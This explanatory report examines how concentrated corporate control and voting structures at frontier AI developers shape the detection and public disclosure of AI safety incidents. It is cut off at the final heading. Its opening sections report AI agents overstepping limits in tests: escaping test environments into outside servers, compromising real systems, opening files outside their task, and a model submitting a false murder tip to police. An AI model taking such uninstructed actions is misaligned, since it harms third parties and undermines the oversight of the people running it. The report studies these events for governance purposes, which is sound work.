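# How Concentrated Corporate Control Affects the Disclosure of AI Safety Incidents

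## What counts as an AI safety incident, and how one becomes public

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits people have set for it. A chatbot may cause an incident by encouraging a suicidal user, and an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may cause one by entering a stranger's computer during a test. Most of the evidence of such events is in logs that belong to the companies that train and run the models. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Regulators and anyone whose systems these models can reach have a practical interest in whether control by so few firms affects what everyone else learns about their failures.

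When the public hears nothing about an incident, the company may have failed to detect it, knowingly withheld it, or had no duty to report it. These explanations can overlap, since a company with no duty to report can lawfully withhold what it knows. They call for different remedies because a reporting law cannot reveal an event that nobody noticed, and better monitoring does not make a company disclose what it finds.

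### Harm done and harm that might have been done

Definitions of an AI incident differ most on whether to include events that harm nobody. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets policy standards, counts an event as an AI incident when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. This can be harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with others and finds a similar requirement that harm has occurred in the European Union's AI Act, though the Act's definition of a "serious incident" sets a higher threshold for several of the same harms.

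Public collections tend to define incidents more broadly. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which volunteers and researchers help to fill, accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event". The AIAAIC Repository also includes events that could have caused harm, but its definition covers only an event "that becomes public". That condition is sensible for a collection of press reports but awkward for studying secrecy, because it excludes any event that a company keeps to itself.

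Under the broad definition given at the start, an agent that crosses a limit has caused an incident even if nobody was harmed. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as when an agent tries to cross a limit and a filter stops it. Other dangerous industries routinely collect reports of near misses to find hazards before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

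On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that defines an AI incident without requiring harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Their term is "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order tells federal agencies to use in place of "AI", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law-firm commentary, sets out the elements of the definition. One or more agents must take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures for limiting the task or keeping humans in oversight. A control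 near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. Five months earlier, a set of NIST workshop slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), had used a cruder division between attacks on AI systems and cases where the use or failure of an AI system "caused harm". An agent that broke out of its test and damaged nothing did not fit well in either group. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans new guidance on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and is still considering a companion part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

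### Three invented cases

Suppose an agent in a cybersecurity exercise leaves its test environment, looks around an outside firm's server and stops, causing no loss to anyone. The US agencies' definition covers this if the action was "significant", a term open to interpretation. The OECD's definition may not cover it unless someone can show that the intrusion itself breached a protected right. Similar events have happened in real tests. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* cites a British government evaluation in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs and investigators found no resulting harm. Those runs could contain up to ten incidents or none, depending on the definition used.

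If a customer tricks a shop's service agent into refunding money the shop never owed, the shop has lost property, so the OECD's definition applies. The EU's would apply only if the loss were serious. The US control definition does not apply, because it covers only "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor an adversary directed. The agencies treat the results of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in what a model reads) as instructed. An executive at a security vendor objects to this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He has services to sell to the potential victims, but the exclusion does affect the record. A developer that attributes an event to an outsider's trick removes it from the control-incident category, and the developer usually holds the evidence for that attribution.

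In the last case, an engineer reads six-month-old logs and finds that an agent had repeatedly opened files outside its task. The delay doesn't change how any of these definitions would class the event, but it does affect what anyone can still establish. A developer's logs show what the agent did, but much less about how it affected people elsewhere, so it may no longer be possible to answer the OECD's question about harm. The logs may still settle the US agencies' question, which is about the agent and its limits. Counting is another problem, which Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved. If the same fault recurred a thousand times, the engineer has found either one incident or a thousand. Anthropic carried out a real search of this sort in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs and found that its models had compromised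 systems at three organisations, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

### Five stages from event to public record

An event must pass five stages before a researcher can find it in a public database. Somebody must notice it (detection), trace it to an AI system and the company behind it (attribution), and write it down in a form that others can use (recording). Then somebody must publish it (disclosure), and it must be added to a database (capture).

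Developers run automated filters on live traffic and slower classifiers over stored logs, but people still catch many of the incidents that the software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which humans, not monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure is only a rough guide to safety incidents, which may be harder to spot because the service keeps working. Incidents are also hard to attribute because the signs are scattered across cloud providers, partner firms and the makers of downstream applications, none of whom sees the whole. A model may also behave differently when investigators recreate the same conditions, as participants at a NIST workshop noted in May 2026. They also asked for common formats for documenting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

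A company that has recorded an incident can tell some audiences without telling others. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses "incident reporting" only for formal notification to a designated government body. Such a report may remain confidential permanently. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Of the three, only disclosure makes an account of the incident public.

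Incident databases can miss incidents that have been disclosed. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draws on news media, while the AIID and AIAAIC also take submissions from the public. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news-based databases hold only a fraction of AI harms and favour acute, dramatic events reported in English over slow, diffuse ones. Databases can also record incidents late. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches on 30 July 2026, but one of the monitor's entries on them, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026), is dated 1 September.

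An incident must get through five stages to end up in a database, and the losses compound. If half of the incidents that reach each stage get through it, about 3% end up in the database. If 80% get through each stage, 33% do. Raising the rate at one stage from 50% to 100%, with the other four still at 50%, only doubles the share from 3% to 6%. These rates are illustrative, and the true ones are unknown.

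The sum also unrealistically treats all incidents alike. Suppose instead that half of them are loud, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and half are quiet, with a 10% chance. The average chance at the first stage is still 50%, but about 30% of all incidents now reach the database. Almost all of these are loud, because only one quiet incident in 100,000 passes all five stages. The database could therefore hold thousands of entries and still contain almost nothing about half of the incidents that occurred.

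A rising count also does not show that systems are getting worse. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines the amount of use, the harm per unit of use, and the likelihood that anyone observes and reports the harm. In one trial of their method, they searched the AIID for conversations in which AI systems encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and twelve for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six of the twelve were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. The jump from two to more than ten thousand is not good evidence that harm grew, because it depends so much on whether someone with data on the whole user base published a figure. Similarly, a developer that searches its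 logs more thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look more dangerous in a raw count than a rival that does neither.

### The Philadelphia tip

Even an incident that passes every stage takes time to do so, and different parts of the delay have different causes. Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. According to Anthropic's explanation in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. The tip went to spam, and no investigator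 saw it.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The public learned of it on 9 October, first from a police press release and then from Anthropic's report, as Ghaffary recounts in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The White House said that Anthropic contacted the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which oversees AI development, that same day.

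The detection lag, from the event to its discovery by the company, was therefore 72 days. The disclosure lag, from discovery to publication, was 11 days, and Anthropic did not inform the police for the first nine of them. When the department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, it combined the two lags. If Anthropic's discovery date is right, failure to detect the incident accounts for 72 of the 83 days of public silence. But that date rests on Anthropic's word, since the police did not know that a machine had written to them until the company told them.

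Mixing up the intervals leads to bad comparisons. The TechRadar article compares the 72 days in Philadelphia with the 84 days OpenAI took to notify Australia of a breach there. The Philadelphia figure ends at detection, while the Australian figure ends when the victim was notified. Notification in Philadelphia took 81 days, nearly as long as in Australia.

The tip is also a useful test of the definitions. The OECD's definition barely covers it, because it did no evident harm. Whether it was a control incident depends on whether a false lead in a murder case is "significant", and on whether an instruction to submit nothing destructive implied a limit that the model broke.

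### Selective disclosure

Selective disclosure means publishing some known incidents or risks and withholding others. Anthropic left the Philadelphia tip out of its July account of other incidents, but that omission was not selective if the company found the tip only in late September. An expert consulted by Reuters suspects that leading AI companies have had further incidents that remain "undetected or undisclosed", according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Failing to detect an incident and withholding a known one are separate failings, but they look the same from outside. Telling them apart requires an internal record, an employee's account or a later admission that shows what the company knew and when.

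A company can also deliberately avoid learning about incidents, by deleting logs early or never reading them. This is a failure to detect incidents, though a chosen one, because the company withholds nothing it has found. Evidence of it would be in the company's retention rules and staffing, since there would be no hidden list of incidents to uncover.

Published accounts can also leave out who was affected. Anthropic's report of 9 October described cases on federal, state and local government websites without identifying the agencies. The company said that some of the affected parties had asked not to be named, according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* in The Business Times. Leaving out a name is less serious than leaving out an incident, and it may be the victim who wants secrecy. But reporters cannot ask an unnamed agency for its version,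 as they could in Philadelphia, where the police had spoken for themselves.

"Selective disclosure" has a different meaning in United States securities law. A listed company discloses selectively when it gives material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would consider important, to some investors or analysts before the rest of the market has it. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") is aimed at that practice. A company that warned a favoured shareholder of a serious breach a week early could violate the rule even if it later published every incident it knew of. Hiding the breach from all investors equally might violate other duties, but not Regulation FD.

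## Who controls the AI companies, and who decides what they disclose

Whether an incident becomes public depends on who in the company hears of it and who has the authority to publish it. Market concentration and concentrated control both affect this, and people often discuss them as one. Market concentration is the degree to which a few companies account for a market, whoever owns them. Concentrated control means that one person or a small group can decide who runs a particular company. If a market had a single supplier owned by millions of small shareholders, none of whom had any influence, one board would decide what the public learned about every failure. If it had forty rivals that each answered to a founder, the founders would make those decisions separately, but nobody inside any of the companies could overrule its founder.

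*Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, treats these as separate threats and argues that the AI industry has both. Its argument about control rests on the difference between equity and votes. Equity is a claim on a company's profits and on its value if someone buys it. Voting control is the power to elect the board, and a holder's share of the votes can far exceed their share of the equity.

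### How 13% of the shares can carry 60% of the votes

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 13 of them, with ten votes each, and other shareholders own the remaining 87, with one vote each. The founder therefore has 130 of 217 votes, or 59.9%, and can win any ordinary vote alone.

More generally, if the founder owns a fraction *s* of the shares, and each of those carries *v* votes while every other share carries one, the founder holds *vs* / (*vs* + 1 − *s*) of the total vote. This is a majority when *s* is greater than 1/(*v* + 1). With ten votes a share, the threshold is one eleventh, so a founder can sell down to just over 9% of the company and still choose its board. Issuing new single-vote shares reduces the founder's voting power only slowly. The company in the example could issue another 42, and the founder would still have a majority.

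These are roughly the proportions at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chair and chief executive, has about 61% of the votes and 13% of the economic interest, according to *Pre-Declaration* (2026), in which the British pension investor Railpen said how it would vote at Meta's annual meeting in May. His share of the vote at the meeting was larger because some small shareholders did not vote. The share counts that Meta (2026) filed afterwards imply that the ten-vote shares, nearly all of them his, carried 66% of the votes represented. If every other share at the meeting had backed a proposal that he opposed, it would have received 34%.

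One proposal at that meeting would have required Meta to report on risks from its use of data in AI, and another would have given every share one vote, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026) reports that the board recommended voting against all the shareholder proposals and that all of them failed. It is harder to tell how much support they had among other shareholders, because Meta combines the votes of the two share classes when it announces results. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* describes a proposal to make Meta publish each class's votes separately.

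### Companies that answer to their founders

Under American company law, shareholders elect the board and the board directs the business, so even a shareholder with most of the votes usually cannot order a company to publish something. A controlling shareholder acts by choosing the directors, and often by serving as chief executive too. Engineers who find an incident normally tell their managers, who tell the board if they think it should know. Managers and directors cannot disclose an incident that nobody has reported to them.

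At Meta, Zuckerberg can order publication as chief executive. He can also block it, since he can replace any director who insists on it. Meta's ownership structure doesn't entitle any independent body to hear about its AI incidents. A 2019 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, does require Meta to tell the agency within 30 days of discovering that someone has compromised the data of 500 or more users. The order would not cover an incident in which an AI agent damaged a third party's server without affecting users' data.

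Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no outside shareholders or public-benefit charter of its own. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, can propose that the lab publish an incident, but Google's management and the board of Alphabet, the parent company, can overrule him. The board answers to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who held just over half of Alphabet's votes according to its 2025 proxy statement. DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for years for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. The lab therefore has no outside trustees or foundation that it must inform about incidents.

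Elon Musk has a stronger position at xAI, which makes the Grok models, than Zuckerberg has at Meta. SpaceX acquired xAI before listing on the stock market in June 2026, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes at the time of the filing. According to Fortune (2026), investors who objected to the share structure said he held 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. They also complained that only holders of the high-vote Class B shares could remove him as chief executive, chair or director, and that he controls those votes. SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A*, an amended version of its listing document, that Musk could elect a majority of the board through his Class B shares alone, and the remaining directors too for as long as he held most of the combined vote.

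Musk can therefore order xAI to publish an incident, and he could remove a director who wanted to publish one against his wishes. SpaceX is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors. Nasdaq still requires an independent audit committee, but that committee mainly oversees the accounts and may hear about an AI incident only if it threatens a large financial loss.

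### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides the choice of directors between its founders and a trust. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect and remove a majority of the board through a special class of stock that carries no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. After the November listing, the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus and lists a bot as co-author. Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no general voting rights.

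Anthropic's founders get 50.1% of the voting power from one additional share, regardless of how much of the company they own, and Anthropic cannot dilute that share by issuing more stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Their shareholdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has one vote on how to use the additional share, so four of them can decide. If no majority forms, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days.

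The trust is meant to correct a weakness of the public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic and OpenAI both use. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this legal form lets directors consider the public but does not make them answerable to it. The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, so they would not lose money if an embarrassing disclosure cut its value. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty at the time of the filing, and the sitting trustees choose new members.

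Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, or a majority of its board could order an incident published. If they refused, the trustees could replace the directors they elect. The trustees could not dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out; a new board would have to do it. One of the trust's four board seats requires an additional approval, according to Zinner, so the trust cannot fill a majority of the board on its own.

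The trust's power may be limited in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic designed the trust with a "failsafe" that lets large majorities of stockholders change the arrangement. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On that reading, the trust could probably prevail over a reluctant manager, but not over founders and employees acting together.

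Unlike the founder-controlled companies, Anthropic has promised to keep an outside body informed. In April 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it manages severe risks, to require regular briefings for the trust. The trust can also now request an external review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI policy, describes two further checks:

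- The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if the company's decision to proceed depends partly on how little its own model adds to the risk that already exists.
- An independent third party must review a report that Anthropic considers "significantly redacted", but only when the model meets a very high threshold of capability.

These provisions mostly concern risk assessments. Anthropic's summary of the April change describes no duty to tell the trust about each incident, and a briefing can omit one. The promise is also easier to change than a charter. The policy was at version 3.2 in April, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a firmer charter provision, which entitles trustees to advance notice of certain major actions by the board,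 but this does not cover an agent's misconduct during a test.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Neither is a founder, so staff have a route to directors who do not manage the company. Because Anthropic, too, is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, can sit on the board's nominating committee. The trustees must notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee.

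### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a business to raise money. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the business has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The foundation's equity was then worth about $130 billion, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's announcement put the foundation's share at about 26% and Microsoft's at about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. These percentages predate OpenAI's later fundraising. Although Microsoft owned slightly more than the foundation, the foundation had the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business.

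OpenAI Group's chief executive, Sam Altman, or its board could order the company to disclose an incident. If the board refused, the OpenAI Foundation could replace it. Microsoft's shareholding does not allow it to block disclosure, but its contracts with OpenAI may require confidentiality about shared systems.

OpenAI's management must brief the foundation's Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations before major releases, under terms the company announced in 2024. The committee oversees safety across both the foundation and the business. Delaware's attorney general, who supervises the foundation as a charity, set further conditions when she agreed not to oppose the company's reorganisation in 2025. Under these conditions, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release, and the foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of significant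 changes to its governance. Neither condition requires OpenAI to report incidents to her.

The committee's independence depends on its members. When the reorganisation took effect, almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The exception was the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Information the company gave the foundation therefore went mostly to people who already helped to direct the company. This overlap is an advantage if the company's board is well informed, but if management withholds information from the board, the foundation doesn't get it either.

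### What OpenAI's directors knew in 2022 and 2023

Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 tested whether a board with formal power receives the information it needs. In 2022 and 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled the whole organisation and had a duty to put its mission before profit. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

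Toner gave the board's side in a May 2024 interview on The TED AI Show. She said nobody had told the board in advance about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and the directors learned of it on Twitter. She also said Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In her view, this made it practically impossible for the board to judge whether those processes worked.

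According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told the board in late 2022 that a joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three enhancements to the still-unreleased GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Hagey writes that the independent directors learned of this from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

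A later dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, released in 2023. Hagey writes that Altman said the legal department had decided the model did not need to go before the safety board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that idea.

OpenAI has responded to some of this. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that ChatGPT had begun as a research project built on a model already available for more than eight months. They added that they had found Altman forthcoming in their dealings with him. Their account of ChatGPT fairly defends the decision not to treat it as a major launch, since few people at OpenAI expected its success, but it does not contradict Toner's statement that the board was not told.

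OpenAI also relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose findings it summarised in March 2024. The firm concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That conclusion is about the directors' motive and leaves open whether they had received accurate accounts of safety reviews. Outsiders cannot check what the firm found on that question because OpenAI published only a summary.

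Ilya Sutskever gave a sworn deposition in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. He confirmed that, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and had sent it only to the independent directors. He also acknowledged that much of his material came from Murati and that he had not checked all of it with the people concerned. His testimony is good evidence that a senior insider thought the independent directors needed a private channel, but it is weaker evidence about the individual episodes because some of what he knew was second-hand.

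Toner and Sutskever both voted to remove Altman and had reason to justify that decision afterwards. Taylor and Summers had reason to defend a chief executive they had kept. The claim about the three enhancements is the most useful because checking it does not depend on anyone's general honesty. The safety board's records would show whether it had approved all three.

If the account of the India test is right, it complicates the three explanations of silence. Some employees knew that the test had skipped a required review, but the directors, who had the power to order disclosure, did not. So although the company had detected the problem, the board could not have decided to withhold it. A rule requiring "the company" to report would not have settled which of these people had to do so, or whether the directors' ignorance excused them.

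### Whether a controller would order disclosure

Concentrated control can also help disclosure. A chief executive who fears dismissal may protect the share price by hiding a failure, but Zuckerberg and Musk could each publish a damaging incident and keep their jobs. A trust can help for a different reason, because its members own no shares and can cite a mission to justify disclosure. Anthropic warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, according to NDTV Profit. That warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim surprise if the company later publishes information that loses it money.

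There is little evidence that controllers use this freedom. The best example is from July 2026, when Anthropic searched its past test runs for incidents that no outsider had asked about and then published three. But the search began after OpenAI's disclosure, when every rival faced the same question, and nobody has publicly reported that the trust ordered it. The search is equally consistent with a company that takes its mission seriously and with one that expected the breaches to come out and preferred to announce them itself.

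OpenAI is an example of restraint by management. According to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026), Altman ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026 as "ill-advised" while concerns about AI safety persisted. The delay may have cost shareholders something, but it did not involve disclosing an incident, and a company under scrutiny may have commercial reasons to wait.

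The four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 are a more awkward case. They had a mission and full legal authority, and only Sutskever had a financial stake in the company. They used that authority against the company's commercial interest but told the public almost nothing about their reasons. Toner gave her account of the safety reviews six months later, after she had left the board. They may have had legal advice to say little, but having no financial stake was not enough to make the three independent directors publish what they knew.

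xAI shows how easily a controller can discard a mission. The company became a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, with a stated purpose of creating a positive effect on society and the environment, and quietly gave up that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. A Nevada benefit corporation has to produce an annual report on the benefit it provides, so xAI gave up a reporting duty along with the purpose. Its lawyers were still describing it in court as a benefit corporation in May 2025, in its litigation against OpenAI, and the change became public only that August.

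## Why concentrated control might reduce disclosure, and why it might not

The argument that concentrated control keeps AI incidents from the public has four premises:

1. The company that runs an AI system holds most of the evidence of what the system did.
2. Disclosing an incident costs the company more than it gains.
3. Few outsiders can find the facts for themselves, or publish them if they do.
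4. Whoever controls the company can enforce silence inside it.

If all four are true, the argument concludes, fewer incidents become public than would under more widely shared control.

Only the fourth premise is about control. The other three could be true of a company with a million small shareholders, whose managers might also prefer to hide a failure. The argument therefore needs evidence that controlling owners keep more secrets than ordinary managers do. Market concentration matters mainly to the first and third premises, because an industry with few companies has fewer separate sets of records and fewer people able to compare them.

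### The company's hold on the evidence

People inside the industry accept the first premise. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, started from the view that developers have far better information than governments about how frontier models are trained, tested and used. Their paper, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed a system in which developers would share safety information with governments, independent experts and each other.

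One objection is that people harmed by an AI system have evidence too. A server's owner has its access logs, and a bereaved family may have a whole conversation with a chatbot on a phone. But victims often have evidence of an effect but not of its cause. The Philadelphia police, for example, had the false murder tip but could not tell that a model had written it.

Businesses that use AI models also see failures, but each sees only its own. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, says that three providers' models account for over 80% of deployments. If the same fault affects a hundred customers of one provider, each customer sees a single odd event, while the provider may be able to see the pattern. The first premise is therefore strongest for near misses and for incidents during tests, which may have no victim, and weakest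 when someone outside the company has a full record of what the model said or did.

### Why silence should look bad

Kolt and colleagues give four reasons why a developer might not want to report an incident. Reporting could reveal commercial secrets, damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits, and its competitors might not report theirs. They add that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests could discourage some companies from testing rigorously. Those companies would then miss some incidents that they would otherwise have found but not reported.

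A well-known objection to the second premise, from economics, is that silence also hurts companies. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) showed that, under certain conditions, outsiders' suspicion can force companies to disclose even bad news.

Suppose outsiders rate each company's safety from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and every score is equally likely. Each company knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If all of them stay silent, outsiders can only assume the average, 0.5. A company that scores 0.8 loses by looking average, so it publishes, and so does every other company above 0.5. Outsiders then know that the silent companies score below 0.5 and average 0.25, so companies between 0.25 and 0.5 publish as well. The average for silent companies falls to 0.125, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst have nothing to gain by publishing.

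*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. A wary buyer would ask which comparisons the salesman left out. A wary customer of an AI company could likewise ask which safety tests the company did not publish.

Unravelling requires that outsiders know the company has evidence, that publishing it costs the company nothing, and that outsiders can trust what it publishes. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, treat whatever a company discloses as truthful and give an auditor or certifier as one possible reason for trusting it. An AI company's account of its own logs often has no such backing.

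The pressure to disclose also depends on whether outsiders can respond to silence, and concentration in either the market or shareholder voting can weaken that pressure. A customer who distrusts one of three large providers has only two others to turn to, and they may be just as silent. The owner of a server that a company's AI agent enters may not be a customer at all, and so may have no business to withdraw. A founder with most of the votes can wait out a fall in the share price that might get another chief executive fired.

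### When outsiders do not know what the company knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers withhold information that would change the share price, even when publishing it would not affect the company's earnings, because outsiders do not know whether the managers have any information to publish. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea, arguing that managers disclose good results and withhold bad ones because investors cannot tell whether silent managers are ignorant or hiding bad news.

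The scale from 0 to 1 is enough to calculate how much companies withhold. Let *p* be the probability that a company has evidence of its own score. Outsiders know *p*, but not which companies have the evidence. A company with evidence publishes it only if its score is higher than *t*, the score outsiders would assume if it stayed silent.

A fraction 1 − *p* of companies are silent because they have no evidence, and their average score is 1/2. Another fraction, *pt*, are silent because they have evidence of a score below *t*, and their average is *t*/2. Outsiders cannot separate these companies, so they give every silent company the weighted average of the two scores. That average must equal *t*:

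*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / (1 − *p* + *pt*)

Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is:

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

The table shows the results for four values of *p*.

| Probability that a company has evidence (*p*) | Score below which it withholds (*t*) | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that are withholding | Share of all companies that are withholding |
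|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 9% |

When half of companies have evidence, those that have it withhold the worst 41% of results. The share withheld falls only slowly as *p*, the proportion of companies with evidence, rises. Even when 99% of companies have evidence, they can withhold the worst 9% of results, because outsiders can't distinguish them from the 1% that have none.

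Better monitoring can also increase withholding at first. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of companies that withhold a bad result rises from 21% to 25%, because more of them have a bad result. Above 0.75, suspicion of silent companies grows fast enough to bring the share down. The public still benefits as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, since the share of companies that publish rises from 29% to 50%.

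In the model, outsiders know *p*. When only the company holds the logs, they have to guess how long it keeps them and whether anyone reads them. Suppose they think a company has a 50% chance of having evidence, but its staff have read all the logs. The company can withhold any score below 0.41, and outsiders will rate it at 0.41 when it does. Averaged over all possible scores, its rating would be 0.59, compared with its true average of 0.5, which is the rating it would get if outsiders knew its staff had read all the logs. A company therefore has a reason to hide how closely it monitors its systems as well as what it finds.

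An outside auditor could reduce this advantage without seeing any incidents, by confirming that the logs are complete and that staff have reviewed them. Outsiders would then know that a company's silence was not due to ignorance.

The model also helps explain why a company might not look for incidents. For any value of *p* that outsiders know, the average rating is 0.5, so a company gains nothing in reputation by searching its logs more thoroughly. If searching costs money, the company needs another reason to do it, such as preventing the next incident.

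Drug trials resemble AI safety tests more closely than earnings forecasts do. *Not Only What But also When*, which extends Dye's model to two periods and two pieces of information, uses the example of a drug company that has trial results but no duty to publish them promptly. Before publishing one result, the company must consider what it may learn later. An AI company that finds one breach in its logs can likewise publish it at once or wait until it has searched the rest.

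### When disclosure is costly

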